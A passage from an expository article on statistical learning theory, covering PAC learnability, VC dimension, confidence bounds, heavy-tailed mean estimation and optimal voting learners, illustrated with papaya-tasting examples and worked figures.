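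The newcomer can therefore estimate R̂ from data. It equals 1 minus twice the average error rate of the best fit to random labels, so each round of random labels requires only one run of ERM. If the best line still gets 49% of the random labels wrong, R̂ is 0.02 and the margin for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 is 4.7 points. But ERM requires finding the half-space with the fewest errors, which the lecture notes *Crash course on learning theory, part 1* describe as computationally hard, so practitioners usually minimise a smoother loss instead.

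A lemma by Pascal Massart shows that R̂ is at most √(2 ln m(n)/n), whatever the data. For half-planes and 10,000 papayas, this limit is 6.1 points. A version of the bound that uses the average complexity adds 1.2 points, giving a margin of 7.3 points, less than half the 1971 figure.

The gain can be larger if the distribution is simple. Suppose the newcomer allows every possible rule, a class with infinite d, but the island grows only ten distinguishable kinds of papaya in equal numbers. If 10,000 papayas are labeled at random, the best-fitting rule picks the majority label within each kind. Among the 1,000 labels for each kind, the majority leads by about 25 on average, so R̂ is about 0.025 and the margin is 5.2 points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that, for any one distribution, uniform convergence holds if and only if the expected logarithm of the number of labelings, divided by n, tends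 to zero.

### The fundamental theorem

PAC learnability requires one sample size for all distributions, so here the VC dimension decides. For yes/no classification, and under mild technical conditions, the following statements are equivalent:

- the class has a finite VC dimension;
- the class has uniform convergence, with a sample size that doesn't depend on the distribution;
- the class is PAC learnable, in the realizable or the agnostic setting.

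Textbooks call this the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. If d is finite, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound implies uniform convergence. Uniform convergence implies learnability by the same argument as for finite classes, in which ERM has an excess risk of at most 2ε. It remains to show that a class with infinite d cannot be learned.

Suppose the class shatters a set of 2n inputs, every new case is drawn from this set with equal probability, and the correct label of each input is fixed in advance by a fair coin toss. Because the class shatters the set, some rule in it makes no errors whatever the labels are, so the problem is realizable. A learner with n examples has seen at most half of the inputs. The sample contains no information about the labels of the rest, so any learner is wrong on each of them with probability ½. A new case is one of these unseen inputs with probability at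 least ½, so the expected risk is at least ½ × ½ = ¼.

This is an average over the coin tosses, so at least one labeling gives the learner an expected risk of ¼ or more. Let p be the probability, over samples, that the risk is at least ⅛ for that labeling. The expected risk is at most p + (1 − p)/8, so p must be at least 1/7. The "no free lunch" theorem has the same figures and the same argument.

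If d is infinite, the class shatters a set of 2n inputs for every n, so no sample size guarantees a risk below ⅛ with a failure probability below 1/7. For example, no method can PAC learn the sine rules, even though they have only one adjustable number. If d is finite, the same argument shows that a learner needs more than d/2 examples for such a guarantee, and finer versions give the dependence on d up to a constant.

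The difficult distribution changes with n, however, so the theorem does not rule out methods that are merely consistent.

### Where the equivalence breaks

The theorem applies to problems with two labels. Many problems have more, and some, such as predicting the next word in a text, have no natural limit. When the number of labels is unlimited, a class can be learnable without uniform convergence.

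*Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which a single label can identify the whole rule. Each rule has its own set A of inputs, and it gives every input in A the label "A" and every other input a blank label. One ERM learner predicts blanks everywhere until it sees a label that isn't blank, which identifies the correct rule. Its risk exceeds ε only if all n examples miss a set of probability greater than ε, so ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. Another ERM learner, having seen only blanks, picks the rule whose set A contains everything except the inputs in its sample. This rule fits the sample perfectly, but if the correct label is always blank, it errs on every input it hasn't seen. The class is therefore learnable, but whether ERM learns it depends on how ERM chooses among the rules that fit the sample equally well.

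Two dimensions now replace the single d used for two labels. The graph dimension determines whether a class has uniform convergence, as Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*. The DS dimension, named after Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, determines whether the class is learnable, as Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce a finite collection of labelings where each labeling has, for every input, a partner in the collection that differs from it on that input alone. With two labels, only the full set of 2^d labelings qualifies, so the DS dimension is the VC dimension. Brukhim and colleagues also settled a question open since the 1980s by constructing an unlearnable class whose Natarajan dimension,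 an older candidate for determining learnability, is only 1.

In the realizable setting, Pabbaraju (2026) showed in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* that the required number of examples is (DS dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant factor. This has the same form as the result for two labels.

Outside classification, there may be no dimension of this kind. In 2019 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and four co-authors described a problem whose learnability can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC. The learner sees a sample from an unknown distribution over finitely many numbers between 0 and 1. It must then name a finite set of numbers that, with probability at least ⅔, contains more than ⅔ of the distribution's probability.

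The task is easy for whole numbers. The learner names every number up to the largest in the sample, and three examples are enough by the argument for thresholds. This works because only finitely many whole numbers come before any given one. No ordering of the numbers between 0 and 1 has that property, but a learner can nest several orderings, adding one for each step up in the size of infinity. This method works if the number of steps from the whole numbers to the real numbers is finite, and otherwise no learner exists. ZFC, the standard set of axioms for mathematics, does not determine whether that number is finite.

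The mathematician K. P. Hart objected that such a learner exists as a function by the axiom of choice but doesn't correspond to any recognisable algorithm. In *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, Hart (2019) proved that no Borel measurable learner exists, and concluded that the problem is impossible, not undecidable. Borel measurability is a weak regularity condition that practical procedures meet. The dispute is about what should count as a learner. The PAC definition accepts any function from samples to rules, which causes no problem in yes/no classification because ERM works whenever any learner does.

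Even when the VC dimension is small, the axioms of set theory may not settle whether a deterministic learner, one that makes no random choices, can succeed from positive examples alone. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) study learners that see only positive examples, like a newcomer who tastes only good papayas, and must return a rule from the class. They construct a class with d = 2 for which ZFC cannot settle whether a deterministic learner exists, although a learner that can make random choices provably succeeds. The result requires enormous sets of inputs. If the inputs can be listed, three combinatorial conditions determine whether a deterministic learner exists.

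Even in ordinary yes/no classification, we can't always determine whether d is finite. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) gives a way to turn any computer program into a hypothesis class, so that knowing whether the class has a finite dimension would reveal whether the program ever halts. No algorithm can answer that question for all programs, so none can decide for every class whether it is learnable.

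## What does the confidence parameter mean, and what does high confidence cost?

Every bound so far fails with probability at most δ, where the probability is over the random draw of the sample. If 1,000 newcomers to the same island each bought their own 90 papayas and used the same learner and class of thresholds, they would learn many different thresholds, each with its own true risk. The guarantee for this case is a risk of at most 5% with δ = 0.01, so on average no more than ten of the 1,000 would learn a threshold with a risk above 5%. Shawe-Taylor and Rivasplata (2018), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describe this spread of risks over repeated samples and call δ the probability of being misled by the training set.

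In reality there is only one newcomer, who buys papayas once, but that is not in itself an objection. Spanos (2013) argues that the "long run" behind such probabilities requires only that the sampling could in principle be repeated.

### Why a good average is not enough

Some theorems bound only the expected risk, which is the average over all possible samples. Such a bound can mislead someone who has a single sample, because the average can be low even when the risk is very high on a few samples.

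The margin of error at confidence 1 − δ depends on which average is used to bound the chance of a large deviation. Suppose the newcomer tests the guidebook rule on 10,000 papayas. The empirical risk then differs from the true risk by at most 0.5 percentage points on average. Markov's inequality turns this average into a margin of 0.5/δ points. Chebyshev's inequality applies Markov's to the squared difference, which gives large deviations more weight, and yields a margin of 0.5/√δ points. Hoeffding's inequality applies Markov's to an exponential of the difference, a step that Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, calls the Chernoff bound. The Hoeffding margin grows only with the square root of ln(2/δ).

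| Margin in percentage points, n = 10,000 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | 10 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Chebyshev | 2.2 | 15.8 | 500 |
| Hoeffding | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

At δ = 0.05, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound almost as tight as Hoeffding's. At δ = 10⁻⁶, Chebyshev's bound is vacuous, and matching Hoeffding's error margin of 2.7 percentage points would take a sample of about 345 million papayas.

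For the guidebook rule, Markov's and Chebyshev's inequalities give wider margins than necessary, since Hoeffding's narrower margin is also correct. But a learner can actually be as unlucky as Markov's inequality allows. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's one-inclusion graph algorithm learns in the realizable setting and has an expected risk of at most d/(n + 1), which is close to the best possible. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the algorithm also has the best possible high-probability bound. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022), in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, proved that it does not always achieve that bound.

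Their idea can be shown with 200 equally common varieties of papaya, of which at most one can be tasty, and in fact none is. The newcomer tastes 100 different varieties, finds them all bad, and must predict the taste of the others. Any 101 varieties give 101 cases, each with a different variety left untasted. If the algorithm wrongly predicts "tasty" in at most one of these cases, its expected error on an untasted variety is at most 1/101, because each variety is equally likely to be the one left out.

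This condition limits how many errors the algorithm makes overall but not which samples lead to them. Aden-Ali and colleagues use an error-correcting code to choose a set of bad samples that includes at least one in 201 of all possible samples. After a bad sample, the algorithm predicts "tasty" for every variety the newcomer hasn't tried. The condition still holds because the code ensures that no set of 101 varieties contains two bad samples. The average risk stays below 1%, yet about one newcomer in 201 gets a rule that is wrong half the time. The full theorem covers many classes of practical interest, including half-planes. For these classes, Markov's inequality is essentially the best guarantee that holds for every version of the algorithm.

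### The price of a smaller δ

When a bound depends on δ through a logarithm, a large increase in confidence widens the margin only modestly. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 papayas, the margin that covers the whole class is 2.3 points at δ = 0.05. Lowering δ to one in a million, a 50,000-fold reduction, raises the margin to 3.3 points, and one in a billion raises it to 3.8. The newcomer could instead keep the margin at 2.3 points and reach one in a million by buying about 20,200 papayas. Improving accuracy takes much more data, since halving the margin at a fixed δ requires four times as many papayas.

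This difference is a good reason to keep ε and δ separate. Valiant originally used a single parameter for both, as does *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, by Valiant and Leonard Pitt. With a single parameter, anyone who requires more confidence must also require more accuracy, which increases the sample size needed.

A small δ protects only against an unlucky random sample. If the sample comes from a market stall that sells only the ripest papayas, it misrepresents the island's papayas, and making δ smaller doesn't correct for that.

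### Turning an even chance into near certainty

Even a learner that succeeds only half the time can be made reliable with a sample size that grows only logarithmically in the inverse of the allowed failure probability. Suppose that, given 1,000 papayas, a learner returns a rule from the class whose excess risk is at most 5 percentage points with probability at least one half. The following procedure lowers the failure probability to one in a million.

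1. Buy 35,600 papayas. Divide 21,000 of them into 21 blocks of 1,000 and keep the other 14,600 as a holdout set.
2. Run the learner separately on each block, which gives 21 rules. The blocks are independent, so the probability that all 21 rules have an excess risk above 5 points is at most 1 in 2^21, or less than half in a million.
3. Test the 21 rules on the holdout set and keep the one with the fewest errors. None of the rules depends on the holdout papayas, so the bound for finite classes applies with |H| = 21. Except with probability of about half in a million, the winner's risk is within 5 points of the best of the 21.
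4. Add the two failure probabilities. With probability at least 1 − 10^(−6), the winner has an excess risk of at most 10 points.

Lowering δ further to one in ten million would take only four more blocks and about 2,000 more holdout papayas. For learners that return rules from the class, the same classes would therefore be learnable even if the definition required success only half the time.

The procedure also converts a bound on the average into a high-probability bound. If the expected excess risk is 2.5 points, by Markov's inequality the excess risk exceeds 5 points at most half the time, which is enough for the procedure to work. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth used it this way for their own algorithm.

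Amplification does not always give the best possible bound. Aden-Ali and colleagues point out that it multiplies the bound by ln(1/δ), whereas the optimal bound in the realizable setting adds a ln(1/δ) term. Ignoring constant factors, the amplified bound is d·ln(1/δ)/n and the optimal one is (d + ln(1/δ))/n. For d = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = one in a million, the bounds are 13.8 and 1.1 percentage points, respectively.

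The argument from Markov's inequality can also fail for learners that may return a rule from outside the class. Such a rule can be better than every rule in the class, which makes its excess risk negative, and the inequality applies only to quantities that are never negative. Very good results on some samples can then offset very poor ones on others in the average. Aden-Ali and colleagues mention an algorithm by Forster and Warmuth for predicting a number from a weighted sum of features. It comes from the same kind of averaging argument, but its excess risk can stay above a fixed level with at least a fixed probability.

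### Losses without an upper limit

Hoeffding's inequality requires losses that lie between known limits. Yes/no classification errors meet this requirement, but squared errors and sums of money may not. If we know only that the losses have a finite standard deviation σ, the error of the plain average can be about as large as Chebyshev's inequality allows.

For example, suppose that one insurance policy in ten million leads to a loss of $3.16 million and the rest lead to none. The expected loss is 32 cents per policy, and the standard deviation σ is $1,000. About one in every thousand samples of 10,000 policies contains a large loss, which raises the sample's average loss to $316. Chebyshev's margin at δ = 0.001 is also $316. If the losses followed a bell curve with the same σ, a margin of $39 would be enough.

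Olivier Catoni pointed out in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010) that no estimator has a lower worst-case mean squared error than the plain average in any model that includes the normal distributions, but that the average looks much worse when judged by its large deviations.

One remedy is the median-of-means. The actuary divides the 10,000 policies into k blocks, averages each block, and reports the median of the k averages. In the example, the large loss can affect only one block, so the median is still zero and the error is 32 cents.

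Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove the general result in a few lines. Let m be the number of losses in each block. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least ¾. The median can be further off than that only if at least half of the blocks are, when no more than a quarter are expected to be. By Hoeffding's inequality this has probability at most e^(−k/8). With k = 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, rounded up, the margin is

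σ√( 32 ln(1/δ) / n ).

As with amplification, the method combines many weak guarantees, and the logarithm comes from the number of blocks.

Catoni's estimator keeps all the data together but gives extreme values less influence. The plain average is the number y at which the differences between the losses and y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator multiplies each difference by a small constant, applies a function that is nearly the identity close to zero but grows only logarithmically far from it, and finds the y at which the results add up to zero. In the insurance example with δ = 0.001, the large loss counts as 9 instead of 123, and the estimate on the unlucky sample is about $23 instead of $316. The actuary needs to know σ, or an upper bound on it, to set the constant.

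At δ = one in a million, the margin is $10,000 for the plain average, about $210 for the median-of-means and $54 for Catoni's estimator. Little improvement on Catoni's margin is possible, because Lugosi and Mendelson show that no estimator can guarantee a margin below σ√(ln(1/δ)/n), here $37, for every distribution with that σ. Their proof compares two distributions that differ only in whether a rare loss is positive or negative. With probability at least 2δ, a sample doesn't contain the rare loss and so gives no information about which distribution it came from.

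Both remedies require the user to choose δ in advance, and a different δ gives a different estimate. The plain average doesn't depend on δ, and for bounded losses Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error at every δ. Lugosi and Mendelson show that if we assume only that σ is finite, no single estimator can keep the logarithmic margin at both a moderate δ and a very small one. For example, suppose the data contain an unusually large number of some rare event. If the true rate is high, this sample is ordinary, and a good estimator should report a high rate. But reporting a high rate is a failure if the true rate is low, and when δ is tiny, such a sample is still too likely to ignore. Extra assumptions can remove this conflict. If the third moment of the losses is also finite, then about √n blocks, up to a constant that depends on the distribution, work for a wide range of δ at once.

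### Several bounds at once

A user who relies on 20 bounds, each with δ = 0.05, has much less than 95% confidence that all of them hold. If the samples behind them are independent, the probability that at least one bound fails can be as high as 64%. Setting δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each bound ensures, by the union bound, that all 20 hold with probability at least 95%. For a single fixed rule and 10,000 papayas, this widens the margin from 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

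As with the weights on rules, the shares can be unequal and there can be infinitely many of them. For instance, the j-th bound can have a failure probability of δ/(j(j + 1)), because these shares add up to δ over all j. Shawe-Taylor and Rivasplata use weights of this kind to cover infinitely many hypothesis classes at once.

The allowed failure probability must also be shared among bounds on the same rule at different times. Suppose the newcomer keeps tasting papayas until the bound on the guidebook rule falls below some target. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a sample size fixed in advance, but here the sample size depends on the results. Each look at the data gives the bound another chance to fail. If the newcomer recalculates it after every papaya and never stops, the bound will eventually fail with probability 1, unless the rule is always right or always wrong.

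An anytime-valid bound holds at all sample sizes at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user may stop at any time and for any reason. A simple way to get most of this benefit is to look only at 100, 200, 400 papayas and so on, and to allow the j-th look a failure probability of δ/(j(j + 1)). With δ = 0.05, the margin at the eighth look (12,800 papayas) is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a sample size fixed in advance. The newcomer may stop at any of these looks, but stopping between them would require a bound that also covers those sample sizes.

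### Before and after the sample

Alquier gives an example of a numerical certificate: with probability at least 0.99, the rule chosen by ERM has a risk of at most 0.12. The 0.99 applies before the sample is drawn, when the rule, its empirical risk and the bound are all random. It is the minimum probability that the bound will be at least as large as the risk. The figure of 0.12 comes from one sample, and another sample would have produced a different rule and a different figure. Once the sample is drawn, the rule has a definite risk that either is or isn't above 0.12, so the 99% is not the probability that this particular rule has a risk of at most 0.12.

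Sometimes the data even show that the sample is an unlucky one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a sample that consists of one input drawn repeatedly, which anyone who knows that the island has many kinds of papaya could recognize as unrepresentative. The threshold learner with 90 papayas, whose risk is at most 5% with probability at least 99%, provides a more detailed example. Suppose the newcomer knows that softness is spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the sample, the softest bad papaya has softness 40 and the hardest good one has softness 50. The learner sets its threshold at 50, but the true threshold could be anywhere between 40 and 50.

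Only about one sample in 1,200 has a gap that wide around the threshold. The risk is at most 5% if the true threshold is between 45 and 50, and more than 5% if it is between 40 and 45. Every threshold in the gap fits the sample equally well, so 99% confidence that the risk is at most 5% is no longer reasonable. If the gap had run from 40 to 42 instead, the risk would certainly be at most 2%. The 99% figure is an average over both kinds of sample.

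Sterkenburg describes two ways to get from the guarantee to a conclusion about the rule in hand. The Fisherian argument, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, is that either the rule's empirical risk is close to its true risk, or something exceptional happened in the sampling. We can reasonably rule out the exceptional event, so the two risks are close. Most people informally read a PAC bound this way. But the argument works only if nothing in the data suggests that the exceptional event happened, and the ten-point gap in the papaya sample does suggest it.

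The other argument follows the statistician Jerzy Neyman and justifies a policy rather than a belief. A user who always acts on the bound, for instance by discarding the chosen rule and trying another class whenever the empirical risk is high, will in the long run be misled by it in at most a fraction δ of cases. The cases can be different problems, since the guarantee holds for every distribution. Sprenger (2008) argues in *Statistical Inference Without Frequentist Justifications* that such long-run justifications are flawed.

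A Bayesian would object that neither argument accounts for how plausible the conclusion was beforehand. Suppose people test a million guidebook rules, each on ten fresh papayas. One rule in a thousand is always right, and the rest are no better than a coin toss. A worthless rule gets all ten right with probability 1 in 1,024, so about 976 of the 999,000 worthless rules pass, along with all 1,000 good ones. The tests were wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand, as Neyman's argument implies, yet about half of the rules that passed are worthless. Someone following the Fisherian argument would accept every rule that passed.

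Neyman's figure is the share of all tests that mislead, and the Bayesian's is the share of worthless rules among those that passed. The Bayesian's figure depends on how many guidebook rules are good, which the tester usually doesn't know. The PAC theorem doesn't use that information, so it holds whatever the share of good rules is, but it also can't give the probability that the rule somebody has chosen is good.

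In practice the two approaches often agree closely. If a rule errs on 12% of 10,000 fresh papayas, a Bayesian who started with no strong opinion would be about 95% sure that its risk is between 11.4% and 12.6%. Hoeffding's interval, 10.6% to 13.4%, contains that range, so this Bayesian would be more than 95% sure that the risk lies within Hoeffding's interval. But some confidence intervals derived purely from sampling theory differ considerably from Bayesian ones, according to the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, as quoted in a comment on the blog post *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026).

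Testing the chosen rule on a holdout set doesn't settle the matter because, as Sterkenburg notes, the holdout bound is also a statement about repeated samples. Sterkenburg doesn't pursue the question further and accepts that guarantees of this type provide a justification. That is easier to accept because greater confidence requires few extra examples. If people test the guidebook rules on 20 papayas each instead of ten, all 1,000 good rules still pass, and on average only one worthless rule does.

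## How small can the worst-case excess risk be made, and by which learners?

A better learner might get by with fewer papayas than ERM, and a better proof might show that ERM itself needs fewer. Both kinds of improvement have a floor. For every learner, and for any d, n, δ and L* in a sensible range, there is a class of VC dimension d and a distribution on which, with probability at least δ,

L(ĥ) ≥ L* + c [ √( L*(d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ],

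where c is a fixed positive constant. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, obtain this form by combining results from a 1996 textbook by Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi. It is a minimax lower bound, which means that it concerns the smallest risk a learner can guarantee on the distribution that suits it least. On a kinder island the same learner may do much better.

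In the realizable setting, L* is zero, so the square-root term vanishes and the lower bound is of order d/n. When L* is large, the square-root term dominates and the lower bound is of order √(d/n). The table shows the expression in square brackets, in percentage points, for d = 3 and δ = 0.05.

| Lowest risk in the class, L* | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.025 |
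| 20% | 1.2 | 0.11 |

With 100 times more data, the lower bound on worst-case excess risk falls by a factor of 100 if some rule classifies every papaya correctly, but only by a factor of about 10 if the best rule misclassifies a fifth of them.

### Why some excess risk is unavoidable

The term d/n arises because a sample can miss part of the distribution. Suppose the island has 101 varieties of papaya. One makes up 92% of the harvest, and the other 100 share the remaining 8% equally. The class contains every possible labeling of the varieties, so d = 101, and a coin toss decides the taste of each rare variety. Someone who buys 312 papayas gets about 25 rare ones on average, which leaves an average of at least 75 rare varieties, or 6% of the harvest, untasted. Any learner mislabels half of those on average, as in the proof for classes with infinite d, so its average risk is at least 3%. Mistakes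 on the rare varieties add at most 8% to the risk, so the risk must exceed 1% with probability at least 2/7.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues used the general version of this argument in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989) to prove that a risk of at most ε requires at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples when ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) raised this lower bound to (d − 1)/(12ε).

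The term ln(1/δ)/n reflects the chance that a sample entirely misses part of the population. Suppose two rules in the class agree on a common variety of papaya and disagree on another that makes up just over 5% of the harvest. A sample of 58 papayas misses the less common variety about 5.1% of the time. All such samples look alike, so a deterministic learner always gives the untasted variety the same label, which is wrong under one of the two rules. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 5% with δ = 0.05 therefore takes at least 59 papayas. The threshold learner that sets its cutoff at the hardest tasty papaya needs exactly 59, so no deterministic learner can do better for that class.

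The square root comes from noise. Suppose there are 100 equally common varieties, and each tastes good either 55% or 45% of the time. Out of 10,000 papayas, the newcomer tastes about 100 of each variety, and the majority of those 100 tastings is wrong about 16% of the time. A wrong choice raises the error rate on that variety by 10 percentage points, so the excess risk averages 1.6 percentage points, and no learner can achieve a lower average.

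Now suppose these noisy varieties make up only a tenth of the harvest and everything else always tastes good. Each noisy variety gets ten tastings instead of 100, so varieties that taste good 66% or 34% of the time are now as hard to classify as the earlier, more evenly split ones were. But mistakes affect only a tenth of papayas, so the excess risk falls to about 0.5 points. This is why L* appears under the square root.

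### Where ERM falls short

ERM comes close to this floor but doesn't reach it. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, give its excess risk as at most a constant times

√( L*(d ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The extra logarithms ln(1/L*) and ln(n/d) both multiply d. On some classes the method's excess risk does include them, so a sharper proof can't remove them.

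Suppose a guidebook lists 2,100 papaya varieties and states that exactly 100 of them taste bad, without naming them. The class contains one rule for each choice of 100 varieties, so d = 100. The 100 bad varieties have died out, and the other 2,000 are equally common and all taste good. After the learner tastes 6,000 papayas, about 100 of the surviving varieties are still untasted. A learner that returns a rule from the class has to call 100 varieties bad, and it cannot tell the extinct varieties from the untasted ones using the sample. About half of its choices are wrong, so it mislabels about 50 of the 2,000 surviving varieties, which is a risk of 2.5%.

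A learner that may choose a predictor outside the class can do better by calling a variety bad only if it has tasted a bad papaya of that variety. On this island it makes no errors. On any other island that fits the guidebook, it errs on a bad variety only if it hasn't tasted that variety. A bad variety with frequency p therefore adds p(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1/(en) to the expected risk. With 100 bad varieties and 6,000 papayas, the expected risk is at most about 0.6%.

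A proper learner, such as ERM, always returns a rule from the class. Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, credits Bousquet and co-authors with a 2020 proof that in the realizable setting, for some classes, every proper learner needs an extra factor of ln(1/ε) in its sample size. ERM does not need this factor for thresholds, which it learns from ln(2/δ)/ε examples.

Hanneke and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the agnostic setting with a similar class. Suppose 2,000 varieties all taste good, but every rule in the class calls exactly 100 of them bad. The best rule calls the 100 rarest varieties bad. Suppose that in a sample of 200,000 papayas, each of those 100 appears about 90 times on average, and each of the others about 100 times. A proper learner would naturally choose the 100 varieties with the fewest papayas in the sample. But many of the 1,900 ordinary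 varieties will be scarce by chance, so about three of every four varieties it chooses will not be among the 100 rarest. The more varieties there are relative to d, the more of them look rare by chance, which produces the factor √ln(1/L*). Hanneke and colleagues show that no proper learner can avoid this factor on such classes.

### Learning by vote

For decades, nobody knew whether any learner could reach order (d + ln(1/δ))/n in the realizable setting for every class. A learner that combines several rules by majority vote turned out to reach it. The vote can be a rule outside the class. For example, the region where at least two of three half-planes predict "tasty" usually isn't a half-plane.

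Simon (2015), in *An Almost Optimal PAC Algorithm*, came close. In the version with three voters, ERM produces one rule from the first third of the sample, one from the first two thirds, and one from the whole sample. The analysis depends on how often two rules err together. Suppose the earlier rule has risk r. Among the examples that only the later rule uses, a number of order rn fall where the earlier rule errs. The later rule fits all of them, so by the usual ERM bound it errs on at most a share (d/(rn)) ln(rn/d) of that region, up to a constant. The probability that both err is therefore of order

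r × (d/(rn)) ln(rn/d) = (d/n) ln(rn/d).

If r is as large as ERM's bound allows, about (d/n) ln(n/d), the logarithm in this product becomes ln ln(n/d). For d = 3 and n = 10,000, this reduces a factor of 8.1 to 2.1. By using more voters, Simon replaced the double logarithm with functions that grow even more slowly, but a small gap remained.

Hanneke closed this gap in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) by letting the training sets overlap. The method sets aside three blocks of examples and divides the voters into three groups, each of which trains without a different block. If one group's vote has risk C·d/n, then on the order of C·d examples in the block it left out fall where it errs. The rules in the other groups fit those examples, so they are rarely wrong in the same places. The logarithm now depends on C instead of n, and for a large enough constant C the combined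 vote has a lower risk than any of the three groups. Each group's vote is built the same way from a smaller block, and the argument proceeds by induction from the smallest blocks up.

Hanneke's method needs about n^0.79 rules, or 2,187 for n = 16,384. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, a method introduced by the statistician Leo Breiman and in common use since 1996, is also optimal. Bagging repeatedly draws examples at random from the sample, with replacement, and trains a rule on each draw. The final rule is a majority vote. Larsen's theorem requires 18 ln(2n/δ) draws, about 242 for n = 16,384 and δ = 0.05, and each draw may be as small as 2% of the sample. Hanneke's argument does not carry over directly, because even a modest number of random draws together include almost every example and leave no block untouched. Larsen instead compared the vote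 with an imaginary one over every possible draw.

### Three rules are enough

Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, studied the simplest possible vote, in which the learner splits the sample into three equal parts, runs the same ERM method on each, and takes a majority vote of the three resulting rules. They proved that its expected risk has the optimal order d/n and conjectured that its high-probability bound is optimal too. They also proved that Simon's three-voter version can't achieve the optimal order, because its double logarithm is unavoidable for some classes. Simon's version trains each voter on more data, but its worst case is worse because the training sets are no longer independent.

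Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (June 2026). With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's risk is at most 10⁷(d + ln(1/δ))/n.

A majority vote of three rules, each trained on a separate third of the sample, errs on an input only if at least two of the rules do. Its risk is therefore at most the sum, over the three pairs of rules, of the probability that both rules in the pair err. Let p(x) be the probability, over random training sets, that a rule trained on one third of the sample errs on input x. Rules trained on separate thirds are independent, so two of them both err on x with probability p(x)². This is 1/4 when p(x) is 1/2, but only 1/10,000 when p(x) is 1/100.

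The remaining step is to bound the share β of papayas for which p(x) exceeds some level a. About βn/3 examples in each training set come from this group. The rule fits them all, so the ERM bound limits its error rate within the group to about d/(βn), times a logarithm and a constant. By the group's definition, that error rate averages more than a, so β is at most of order (d/(an)) ln(e/a).

For a single rule, these limits mean that each tenfold range of p(x), down to about d/n, can contribute at least as much to the risk as the range above it. For example, papayas with p(x) between 0.01 and 0.1 can contribute at least as much as those with p(x) between 0.1 and 1. The number of ranges grows with ln(n/d), which produces ERM's extra logarithm. For a pair of rules, the squaring makes each range contribute much less than the one above it, so the total stays of order d/n however many ranges there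 are.

This argument bounds only the average risk. For a high-probability bound, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy bound the average of the q-th power of the overlap between two rules, which gives large overlaps more weight. The q-th power is the probability that both rules err on all of q fresh papayas. They add the papayas one at a time and show that each multiplies the bound by at most a constant times (d + q)/n. Markov's inequality with q close to ln(1/δ) then gives the theorem.

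According to the paper, its authors used AI to shorten this proof. Rawal had found a much longer proof, and they used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 Pro to check intermediate calculations and look for local simplifications. They then condensed the proof into a problem statement with a few hints and kept removing hints, testing each time whether the model could still recover the main steps. They ran the resulting prompt repeatedly, and one run led to the published step-by-step argument, which they checked and wrote themselves. On June 8, 2026, they also gave GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the problem statement without hints, and neither produced a complete proof.

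### When no rule is perfect

Voting doesn't carry over directly to the agnostic setting, because a majority vote can have twice the average risk of the rules it combines. Doubling a risk of order d/n changes only the constant. But if each rule has a risk of 20%, the vote could be wrong on 40% of papayas, and the excess risk would no longer shrink as the sample grows.

Hanneke and colleagues found the first learner that provably beats ERM in this setting. The learner looks for two rules in the class that are both nearly optimal but disagree on a noticeable share of papayas. Suppose each rule errs on 10% of papayas and they disagree on 4%. Exactly one rule is wrong on each papaya where they disagree, so these papayas account for 4 of the rules' combined 20 percentage points of error. The other 16 points come from papayas that both rules get wrong, which make up 8% of all papayas. The rules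 agree on 96% of papayas, so each rule's error rate there is only 8/96, or about 8.3%.

The learner repeats this search within the region of agreement until the best risk there is small or no such pair is left. In either case, ERM's bound there has no extra logarithmic factor, because the logarithmic term shrinks when the best risk is small or when all good rules are nearly the same. A separate run of ERM handles the papayas on which some pair disagreed, which are rare enough that even a crude bound adds little to the excess risk.

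This removes the factor √ln(1/L*) but leaves a factor of ln⁵(n/d) in the other term. For d = 3 and n = 10,000 that factor is about 35,000, so the bound has the optimal order only if L* is not too small.

Mathiasen and colleagues removed the remaining factor in August 2026. Their learner matches the lower bound, up to a constant, at every value of L*, and it does not need L* or δ as input. It predicts each example from the others, then averages, then chooses a cut-off.

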